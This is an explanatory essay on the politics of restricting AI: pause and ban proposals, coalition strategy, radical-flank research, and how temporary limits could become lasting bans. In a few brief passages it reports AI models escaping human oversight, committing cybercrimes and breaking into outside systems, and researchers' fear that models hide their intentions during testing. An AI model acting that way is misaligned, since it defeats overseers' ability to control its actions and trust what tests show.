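# Building political support against dangerous AI and the risk of banning useful AI

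## The two dangers and the kinds of restriction in dispute

AI safety campaigns try to win laws and public support against AI systems that could do harm on a vast scale. Campaigners disagree about which of two political failures to fear more. The first is too little restriction. If too few voters and legislators care, a company may build or release a dangerous system because no effective rule stops it. The second is a lasting ban. If the campaigns succeed too well, governments may block AI, including useful kinds, for decades with no fixed end. Such a ban can also be de facto, meaning that the technology stays legal but rules and delays make it impractical to build or sell.

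Advocates have limited money and credibility, and building support against dangerous AI takes different work from preventing bans on useful AI. They can spend a year's budget on advertisements and rallies that raise alarm, or on lawyers who write exemptions, expiry dates and narrow definitions into bills. Credibility is harder to divide than money. A group that has told voters AI may kill them will struggle to persuade the same voters, a few years later, that a rule on hospital software goes too far. But if it first warns about overregulation, it may have no following when a dangerous system arrives.

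Advocates who call AI dangerous mostly mean loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Mild versions have already happened. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies cited AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes (ARI, 2026). In mass-casualty misuse, a person uses AI to cause the harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such weapons could threaten millions.

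In the same essay, Amodei expects AI to produce drug candidates for diseases that no one has treated successfully, one benefit that a ban would forgo. Approval typically takes seven or eight years in America or Europe, and he fears that regulators will be overwhelmed when many more candidates arrive. He therefore wants stricter rules for the most capable models and faster approval for the medicines they help discover.

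### How the dispute arose

The argument took its present form in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter signed by thousands of scientists and business people. It called for laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That September the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity with close ties to the AI safety field, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was and whether it would help.

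By 2025 part of the field had moved from quiet work inside laboratories and governments to street campaigning. Activists went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described a field split over whether to stay small or seek a mass following. On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million, launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who do not. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. In March 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) copied that demand, along with the wording of the 2023 letter, into a draft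 bill against new AI data centres.

The incidents of summer 2026 moved opinion further. A forum post, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, names a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as the main reason a pause or slowdown had come to seem likely. On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, the first such call from a prominent American politician, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Online video makers who claim a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers began collecting signatures for a global slowdown through Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign. Even Anthropic had suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower development if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

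### A ladder of restrictions

"Restricting AI" covers proposals that have little in common. This table lists them roughly from lightest to strictest.

| Restriction | What the rule requires | What developers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Companies publish their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents | Train and release any model |
| Testing or licensing | Government or approved outside testers examine each frontier model, and the government can block it | Release any model that passes |
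| Triggered pause | Development stops when tests show an agreed level of danger | Work freely until then, and resume once safeguards catch up |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody builds AI above a set level of ability | Build and sell everything below that level |
| Halt to all advanced AI | Nobody develops models more capable than today's | Use and adapt existing models |

California, New York and Illinois have already adopted the lightest of these restrictions, passing disclosure laws in 2025 and early 2026 with Anthropic's support. Amodei says the company asked for no more at the time because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a stricter law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for rules like those the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft. Outside testers would examine large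 models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block a model that failed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three bills in Congress that would grant this kind of blocking power.

In November Amodei went further and proposed a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). One version is a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before using it for such research. A speed limit falls between testing and a pause. Within about a year, Amodei, one of the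 industry's most prominent figures, had moved from backing disclosure to asking for a legal limit on the pace of progress.

A ban on superintelligence could be the narrowest of the strict options, depending on how the law defines the term. Most people use it for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI with roughly human breadth of ability. If Brockman was right, a law aimed at future systems could cover a product already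 on sale. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running, so it combines a ban with a pause.

Even the strictest option would allow some uses of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, set out their version in an online supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?* They would halt research and development on advanced AI but leave existing chatbots and self-driving cars alone, and they would exempt medical AI so long as it had oversight and stayed specialised. Governments would have to confirm that nobody was using AI chips to develop more capable systems, and the better they could check, the more ordinary uses they could allow.

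### Arguments that miss each other

The blogger Scott Alexander summed up the 2023 debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* and sorted its positions into five.

The open letter requested a *simple pause*, in which every company stops for six months. Nobody in the debate defended it. Most participants thought companies would need that long to prepare their next large model anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so developers could make one sudden jump when it ended, a problem known as compute overhang. Gradual progress at least lets researchers find faults in weaker systems first.

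A *surgical pause* comes later, just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study. It can last almost as long as the careful developers' lead over their rivals. If Western laboratories are two years ahead of China, they can stop for slightly less than two years without falling behind. The weakness is that nobody may know when the danger point is near or how large the lead is.

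A *regulatory pause* lasts until a competent agency exists. David Manheim, one of the debaters, proposed a body like the Food and Drug Administration that would readily approve small models and routine uses but test frontier models for warning signs, such as the ability to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Alexander expected such an agency to be overcautious, as he thinks drug and housing regulators are, but thought that might be acceptable if the alternative was extinction. The agency would instead be too lenient if an AI system could deceive its examiners.

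People who expect that kind of deception tend to favour a *total stop*. Alexander doubted it could last more than a few decades, because some countries would refuse to join, and better algorithms and cheaper chips would eventually let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers.

The last position is *no pause*. Nora Belrose, its main defender, predicted in *AI pause will likely backfire* that under a pause, illegal laboratories would appear, the least careful researchers would move to countries without one, and enforcement would weaken as hardware got cheaper.

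Alexander's scheme doesn't include a ban on superintelligence alone, which became a prominent demand only later. Otherwise it fits the ladder well, and it explains why so much of the debate was between people discussing different proposals. Belrose's predictions are a strong objection to a long halt that only some countries observe, but a much weaker one to an agency that tests models and approves most of them. Manheim concluded afterwards, in remarks that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, that many opponents had been attacking something other than what supporters were suggesting.

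Clearer terms would not have ended the argument, though. Belrose also opposed a pause that every country joined, arguing that a global government strong enough to enforce it would make permanent tyranny more likely. Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little about values. People who expect alignment (making AI systems reliably do what humans intend) to go well oppose a pause, and most of those who expect it to go badly would change their minds about a particular system if the evidence showed it was safe.

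The confusion has continued since the debate. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Amodei replied that whether regulation helps or hurts depends on its content. By December, experts and lawmakers in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) were making the opposite complaint, that his slowdown would still allow dangerous progress.

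### What "ban" has meant in the past

Advocates on both sides cite technologies that governments supposedly banned, but they use the word loosely. Nuclear power stayed legal in the United States. Alexander writes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prevented any plant from being built between 1975 and 2023, which is too strong, since utilities kept finishing reactors they had already started. New projects nearly ceased, so the closest term is a de facto ban. Germany did close its reactors by law. The American rule on supersonic flight barred civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land but not over the oceans, so Concorde could serve New York until 2003. Governments restricted genetic engineering in some uses and places. Europe had what *Efficacy of AI Activism* calls a "de-facto moratorium" on genetically modified organisms, while American farmers planted modified crops on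 a large scale. When Matthew Barnett warned in the 2023 debate that a temporary AI pause could become indefinite, he drew on nuclear power and genetic engineering, so the strength of his warning depends partly on which kind of "ban" each case was.

### The main camps

At the permissive end, the funders of Leading the Future and like-minded investors want rapid development and distrust most new rules. Belrose and others in the no-pause camp accept that AI could be dangerous but expect a pause to increase the danger. ARI and its allies, who include consumer groups as well as AI safety organisations, want binding government standards and independent audits, but not a ban. Anthropic's leadership wants mandatory testing now and tighter limits as the danger grows. Team Human's organisers want governments to slow the whole field by international agreement. Campaigners such as Andrea Miotti want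 to outlaw superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Legislators in Washington and London have taken up the idea (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

Another camp wants to avoid both failures by placing strict limits on a few systems and allowing more freedom for nearly everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares belong to it despite the severity of their main demand. They think the United States regulates drugs, housing and nuclear power far too heavily, and they suggest that a society worried about losing progress in AI should build more reactors and run more medical experiments. A comment in the newsletter Roots of Progress takes a similar position from a technologically optimistic standpoint. It calls the contest between "safetyism" and its opposite a false dichotomy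 and cites the containment structures of nuclear plants as a safety measure that worked while the reactors kept running. The practical difficulty for this camp is that legislators would have to define the few dangerous systems and then keep that definition from shifting. The wording of the Sanders bill suggests that even writing the definition is hard.

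## How a coalition against dangerous AI is built and how its aims can shift

Whether legislators keep a restriction narrow depends a good deal on who is pressing them. A campaign usually turns public worry into law in four steps. First, the issue becomes salient, meaning that enough people think of it when they vote or complain. Second, some of those people organise. Third, their organisation settles on a demand. Fourth, legislators come to expect that meeting the demand will win votes. A campaign can fail at any step, or it can complete all four with a different demand from the one its founders intended.

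### From worry to votes

Protests often draw attention to the protesters rather than their cause. Between 2022 and 2025 the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked roads and interrupted sports events to win one policy, an end to new oil and gas licences. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people in July 2023, when the group's publicity was near a peak. The sample was not nationally representative, but 83% had heard of the group and only 17 of the 250 could say with reasonable accuracy what it wanted. A news database classed almost as many articles about the group under tennis as under climate change.

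Organising is harder when the danger is abstract. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Among other things, the movement demanded that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did too.

A coalition's demand has to be simple enough for a placard and exact enough for a bill. Duties to disclose safety tests are easy to draft, but few people will march for them. "Stop AI" is short enough for a placard, but it leaves others to decide what counts as AI.

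The last step depends on how legislators interpret a movement's support. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), points out that politicians care little about the 5,000 votes inside a movement and treat those people as a sign of a much larger public mood. But politicians don't have to respond to that mood with an effective law, and a weak bill with "AI safety" in its title may satisfy most of the voters who wanted something done.

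All four steps worked in summer 2025, when Congress considered a freeze on state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Sen. Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition, and 99 senators voted to remove the freeze. It helped that the demand was easy to state and meet, since senators only had to delete a clause.

### The case for a broad coalition

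Supporters of a broad coalition point to small protests like the one outside Anthropic. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, concludes that a campaign about extinction alone will never match the industry's money. He argues that it needs allies who already have members and votes, and that those people care about jobs, surveillance, their children and nearby data centre construction. McCoy calls these worries symptoms. He says the underlying problem is that a small set of investors and executives is gathering power without any check, and that people who fear extinction want to stop this too.

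John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most but thinks campaigners must approach the subject by "side roads", through people's other concerns about AI. Transformer gives the example of an imaginary family in Ohio. The father worries about new AI policies at his office, one child is absorbed in ChatGPT, another wants to leave college for construction work, and a developer is building a data centre behind the local school. Sherman would recruit the whole family and have them speak to their neighbours. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, complains that the field rarely tries anything without firm proof that it will work, which rules out a mass campaign because nobody has run one yet.

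The quieter approach has a mixed record. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a fairly modest bill requiring safety plans and audits for the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after AI companies lobbied against it. Insiders helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. Transformer reported in 2025 that the Trump administration had rescinded the order and that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the Act.

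The case for a broad coalition depends on different worries leading to the same rules. Independent audits and legal liability, for example, would help both a parent suing over a chatbot and a scientist worried about engineered viruses. But blocking a data centre in one town may only move it to the next, and an age limit on chatbots doesn't make frontier models less dangerous.

### Leicht's case against a movement

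Leicht thinks a mass movement would do more harm than good, even by the standards of people who fear extinction. His first argument is that a movement's demands have to keep changing to stay useful, because nobody knows yet which laws would make AI safe. That depends partly on how competitive Chinese models are, and on how much of a model's ability comes from training and how much from the computing it does while answering. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around rules for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, would now be asking for something unworkable. A small group of experts can drop a demand quickly, but people who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal and split the movement. Leicht compares such a movement to Britain's Leave campaign, which united people with very different grievances around leaving the European Union but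 could not carry them to another cause afterwards.

Progress in reducing extinction risk is also hard to see. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count deaths on the road. There is no similar count for extinction risk, and some apparent victories might increase the danger. If public pressure stops companies from releasing their most advanced models, the companies may keep using them internally, where outsiders know less about them.

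Without a stable demand or a measure of success, a coalition's members drift towards neighbouring causes that have both. Leicht calls this capture. The movement would survive, but its founders would no longer direct it. Anger at corporations, fear of unemployment and concern for the environment all have more political pull than fear of losing control of AI, and Leicht expects the 2028 presidential election to strengthen that pull.

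Leicht also fears that organised support will look manufactured. In his account, the 2025 freeze failed because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety funders had spent the previous year building groups on the populist right, supporters of the freeze could have dismissed opponents' calls by tracing them to those funders. Officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety money went. He thinks they would soon discount every objector, including people who would have objected anyway.

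Protests can also damage experts' reputations. Most people know little about AI safety, so a noisy protest might be the first they hear of it. Opponents would blame respectable researchers for whatever the protesters did, especially if the same donors funded both. Leicht recalls how badly the field suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and donor convicted of fraud.

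As an alternative, he proposes narrow groups that each speak for one constituency on one problem. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse images. Artists could organise over copyright, and workers over automation. A group with a fixed subject is harder to capture, and an embarrassment at a protest organisation would do it little harm. Safety advocates could then ally with different groups on different issues. But such allies have no reason to stay for the fight over catastrophic risk, and an artists' group that wins good licensing terms may well stop campaigning.

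### The replies and the record of 2026

McCoy replies in Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws whatever safety advocates do, and that the constituencies that take part will shape them. If Leicht's experts stay away, McCoy argues, a populist coalition will form without anyone who cares about extinction. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has a more practical answer to the problem of capture. His group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they accept its solutions. That prevents new members from changing the group's demand, but it can't help if the demand itself becomes outdated.

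Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that experts underrate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. She thinks climate groups with very different methods hold together because they share a goal, to slow and reverse warming. She was unsure whether striking screenwriters, opponents of data centres and AI researchers could agree on a shared goal of their own.

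The forum essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accepts that AI safety must be political but argues that it should stick to one issue. It blames the polarisation of climate policy partly on fossil fuel companies, which spent decades branding it as left-wing, and partly on activists, who helped them by taking sides on everything else. It recommends that safety organisations stay neutral on other issues and cultivate champions in both parties. One reader objected that the left already wanted to restrain AI, and that safety-minded people who avoided the left had ended up working for the companies now racing each other.

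Events since then have partly matched Leicht's predictions. Capture looked likely in March 2026, when Sanders's draft bill targeted data centres. But by September he was campaigning against superintelligence by name, so the populist cause had not displaced concern about extinction. A broad coalition may not be the only reason, since Sanders had also met Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley in February, and Leicht prefers this kind of expert persuasion.

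Leicht wrote in 2025 that the field had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union. A ban on superintelligence is that ambitious, and campaigners have kept to it for more than a year. His worry about outdated demands still applies, because a definition fixed in law could soon cover products that people use every day. Campaigners can also now count incidents, since companies have disclosed cases in which their models broke into outside systems. But the count depends on how hard companies look and how much they admit, so it is a much weaker guide than road deaths.

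The coalition has faced the predictable charge that its support is manufactured. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed warnings about AI as "propaganda" and blamed "unaccountable dark money". The charge has not stopped legislators from taking up the subject, although officials may have discounted particular groups in private.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some members of a coalition may want a rule because they will profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983 with the example of American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day each week. Politicians could accept the bootleggers' help while giving the Baptists' reasons in public, and the two groups never had to meet.

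Many campaigners against dangerous AI have sincere moral motives, and critics usually cast the largest laboratories as the bootleggers, who support regulation because they profit from it. If a compulsory safety test cost $10 million per model, Anthropic or OpenAI could easily afford it, but it could put a small competitor out of business. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen accused some chief executives of wanting a government-approved cartel.

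The accusation fits some companies badly. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helps fund Leading the Future's campaign against strict rules. If those rules would enrich OpenAI, he is spending money against the company's interest. Anthropic is harder to judge. The speed limit that Amodei proposes would slow Anthropic's research, but also that of any rival trying to catch up.

People who fear a lasting ban should probably worry more about bootleggers outside the AI industry than about those inside it. A frontier laboratory wants its rivals restricted, but it needs AI to stay legal. A professional body whose members compete with AI, or a film studio that wants to keep out cheaper rivals, can profit from restrictions on useful AI itself. Talk of catastrophe gives these groups a more respectable argument than fear of competition. They also have good reason to stay involved after the vote, when the moral campaigners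 have moved on, because the wording of the rules drafted then decides who gains.

### Whether radicals help or hurt moderates

The radical flank effect is the change in support for moderate groups caused by more extreme groups in the same cause. Extremists may increase that support by making moderates look reasonable by contrast, or reduce it by making everyone in the cause look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in all. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either kinder farming or an end to all use of animal products. The researchers also varied the group's methods, from peaceful marches to dousing meat lorries with blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it. The second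 experiment did the same with climate groups.

Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but increased support for the moderates. Average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on the first experiment's scale and from 69.3 to 73.2 on the second's. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). A radical agenda did not significantly change support for the moderates. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably sharpened the contrast, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge.

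Social Change Lab looked for the effect in a real campaign. Through the polling firm YouGov, it surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not follow that pattern, and people already unsympathetic to the movement may have turned slightly further against those policies. A United Nations climate summit overlapped with the protests, so the blockade may not explain the whole rise. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the survey in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

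A much larger experiment found no such benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a test on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who learned about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and the moderate group gained no support. In two smaller studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, participants disliked disruptive activists but did not turn against the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine (2025).

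Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign had no lasting effect on opinion about climate change or oil licences. However, politicians cited the group's protests to justify giving the police and courts more power over demonstrators. Ministers also used guilt by association against the Labour Party, calling it the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil even though Labour had called the group "pathetic".

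AI campaigners will probably get less help from radicals than climate groups did. By 2022 most people in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, and half supported Friends of the Earth, so the public could tell the two groups apart. Singh says people outside Silicon Valley and Washington usually respond to AI safety people with "Who are you guys?" Social Change Lab suspected that radicals help moderates most in large movements whose factions are easy to distinguish. Simpson and colleagues warn that radicals could hurt moderates if opponents persuade the public that the two are the same people.

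Most radical AI groups have extreme aims but lawful methods. They want to stop all frontier development, and they pursue this with petitions and permitted marches. In the experiments, extreme methods rather than extreme aims helped moderates. The research therefore gives little support to campaigners who hope that demanding a total ban will make licensing look mild.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

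Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn the building and kill everyone inside, had written against AI companies, and was carrying a list of executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer said in July that he had acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

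His ties to the movement were thin but easy to find. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which moderators warned him about because it was ambiguous. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) adds that he held no role and attended no events. He had also visited the forum of Stop AI, a more confrontational group, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says its moderators told him it would, and he then stopped posting. The two groups' similar names made them easy to confuse. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

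Opponents blamed a much wider group. According to NonZero Newsletter, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, connected the attack to the "Doomers" and said that spreading such ideas does "have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported similar accusations from other Silicon Valley figures. But Fortune (2026) traced part of the backlash to AI executives' own frightening forecasts, such as Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months.

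The attempt at guilt by association came as Leicht had predicted, but it is hard to find much damage from it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack at once. The institute is also PauseAI's largest single funder, the kind of tie Leicht expected to drag respectable organisations down, yet a sitting senator spoke at its event in Washington five months after the attack. The summer's incidents with AI models may have hidden a loss of support, but nobody can measure that loss without a survey like the one in Britain.

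Moderate groups can make themselves harder to discredit by association if they cut ties early. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

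The attack also exposed a risk of building a broad coalition. Safety groups condemned it, while many social media users with no connection to them cheered, according to Transformer. A week earlier, there had been an armed attack on the home of an Indianapolis politician who supported a local data centre. Anger at AI companies has sources besides the fear of extinction, and a coalition that recruits angry people will get some who are dangerous. PauseAI argues that organised campaigns give frightened people a peaceful way to act and someone to urge restraint. Weiss-Blatt thinks the campaigns cause the fear. Both could be right about different people, and a single case in which the defence cites psychosis can't show which effect is larger.

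### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered progressives, conservatives and AI safety advocates in Washington for its Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who wanted guardrails. Bannon, who spoke next, said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Both criticized the same companies and the same concentration of power, much as McCoy had recommended.

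Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders and Bannon wanted nearly opposite policies on China. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. A treaty would require each government to check what the other was building, while cutting China off completely would end much of the contact that makes checking possible. A president could threaten a cutoff to win a treaty, but in Curi's account neither man suggested it.

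The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration avoids the conflict by staying general. It calls for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. A legislator could sign it in good faith and still not know how to vote on chip exports or a testing agency. By September the coalition had public attention, organisation and famous speakers from both sides, but no agreed demand. Sanders used the occasion to promote his own demand, a bill to ban superintelligence that he planned to introduce with Casar the following week.

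Such a coalition is better at stopping things than at designing them. The followers of both men could fight another freeze on state AI laws together, because they would only need to agree that they opposed it. To win a law that requires tests of frontier models and clears most of them, they would have to agree on thresholds, examiners and exemptions, then stay united while companies and rival campaigners lobbied for changes. Blocking a data centre is much easier, since neighbours can oppose one without agreeing on what people should be allowed to do with its computers.

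## How a limited restriction can turn into a lasting ban

Campaigners who win a halt to AI development must also agree on when it ends, which would be hard for an alliance like the one in Washington. Matthew Barnett thought a halt meant to last months could continue for decades. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he put the chance of a long, open-ended restriction on AI at between 10% and 50%.

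### Barnett's estimate

A restriction counts towards Barnett's estimate if it delays the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone, and has no fixed, predictable end. Suppose that AI able to run a company would be common by 2030 without any rules. A law that delayed this until 2045 would count if nobody could say beforehand when the law would lapse. A twelve-year moratorium with an end date set in the statute would not count, even though it might do nearly as much harm.

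Barnett's range is a judgement that he supports with precedents but no calculation. He also doesn't separate justified restrictions from mistaken ones, so a restriction that prevented AI from killing millions of people in 2031 would still count towards the estimate. The estimate therefore covers more than the loss of AI that people could have used safely, which is the failure that worries opponents of a ban.

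Scientists or governments soon lifted some of the moratoriums Barnett cites, such as those on recombinant DNA in 1974 and on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) in 2014. Others became law, including those on human cloning and on nuclear tests above ground. The nuclear example is more complicated than Barnett suggests. The great powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union later resumed and exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. After the moratorium broke down, governments had to negotiate the lasting ban, which they signed as a treaty in 1963.

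### Three routes to a lasting ban

Barnett describes three ways a lasting ban could come about. Governments could ban advanced AI openly because people come to fear it, as they fear human cloning. They could announce a temporary halt and keep extending it, much as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 led to a permanent phase-out. Or they could leave AI legal but keep adding requirements until hardly anyone could build it, which is how he explains the stagnation of American nuclear power.

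By late 2026, legislators had drafted a possible starting point for each. The Sanders and Casar bill combines an outright ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced development. The pause's end date depends on how quickly officials set up a new regulator, which some of the bill's supporters may not want to hurry. The bills that would let the government test and block frontier models could lead to a de facto ban if the tests kept growing.

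A regulatory ratchet is a pattern in which governments add rules after each alarm and seldom remove them. Suppose an office tests new models for four dangers and takes six weeks. Legislators add a fifth test after a scandal over chatbots and children, a review of each laboratory's security after a theft of model files, and a review of political uses after a disputed election. Each addition is sensible, but approval now takes two years. If developers replace their best models every few months, a model would be long out of date by the time it was approved, and the rules would in effect ban current models even though no legislator had voted for a ban.

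Officials have reasons to let a limited restriction become a lasting ban. They may lose their jobs if they approve a model that later helps someone make a weapon, but if they refuse one that would have helped find a drug, the patients will never know whom to blame. Companies that have already paid for compliance may also want new competitors to face the same costs.

Governments have also moved to relax AI rules, though. President Biden's executive order was revoked, and the European Union has taken steps to weaken its AI Act. A new president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while a statute that creates an agency would be much harder to reverse. But the European example suggests that governments can loosen even statutes when they worry about falling behind.

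### What would keep a halt in place

Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary halt by default because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. Many researchers fear that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination, so good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that it is safe. If a law required companies to prove safety before resuming, he thinks they could not do so within six months, and perhaps not for decades or centuries.

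The technical part of this argument still holds. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). But a law could set a condition other than proof of control. Christiano wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and American laboratories could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Good security is hard to achieve, but inspectors can check for it, so a pause with this condition could end.

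The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence sets a much vaguer condition for lifting the ban: broad scientific agreement and strong public support. Its signatories name no body to decide when scientists agree broadly enough, so a few prominent dissenters could keep the ban in place for years. Barnett's argument applies well to this call but poorly to a bill that requires testing models for a short list of dangers.

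His next reason is that people with other aims may take over the halt. Workers who fear for their jobs and people who simply dislike change could defend it for longer than its founders had promised it would last. In 2023 this was mostly conjecture. Three years later, many of those people have joined the coalition, and Sanders has borrowed the language of scientists worried about extinction for his draft bill on data centres. No government has yet halted frontier AI, so nobody knows whether these allies would keep defending a halt once they had won it.

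Anyone trying to prolong a halt would face determined opposition from Leading the Future and its donors, and even those in the industry who advocate caution want AI to be built eventually. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for slower gains in capability but also argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Public support for the companies would probably depend on what the halt covered. Most proposals leave existing models on sale, so voters would keep their chatbots, and few would miss models that had not been built. A halt on new development alone may therefore be easier to prolong than one that took away products people use.

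Barnett's last reason is the compute overhang, the sudden jump that developers could make once a halt ended. Belrose assumed in the same debate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could use 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year halt and 256 times as much after twenty years. Governments would expect the jump and might extend the halt to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump larger.

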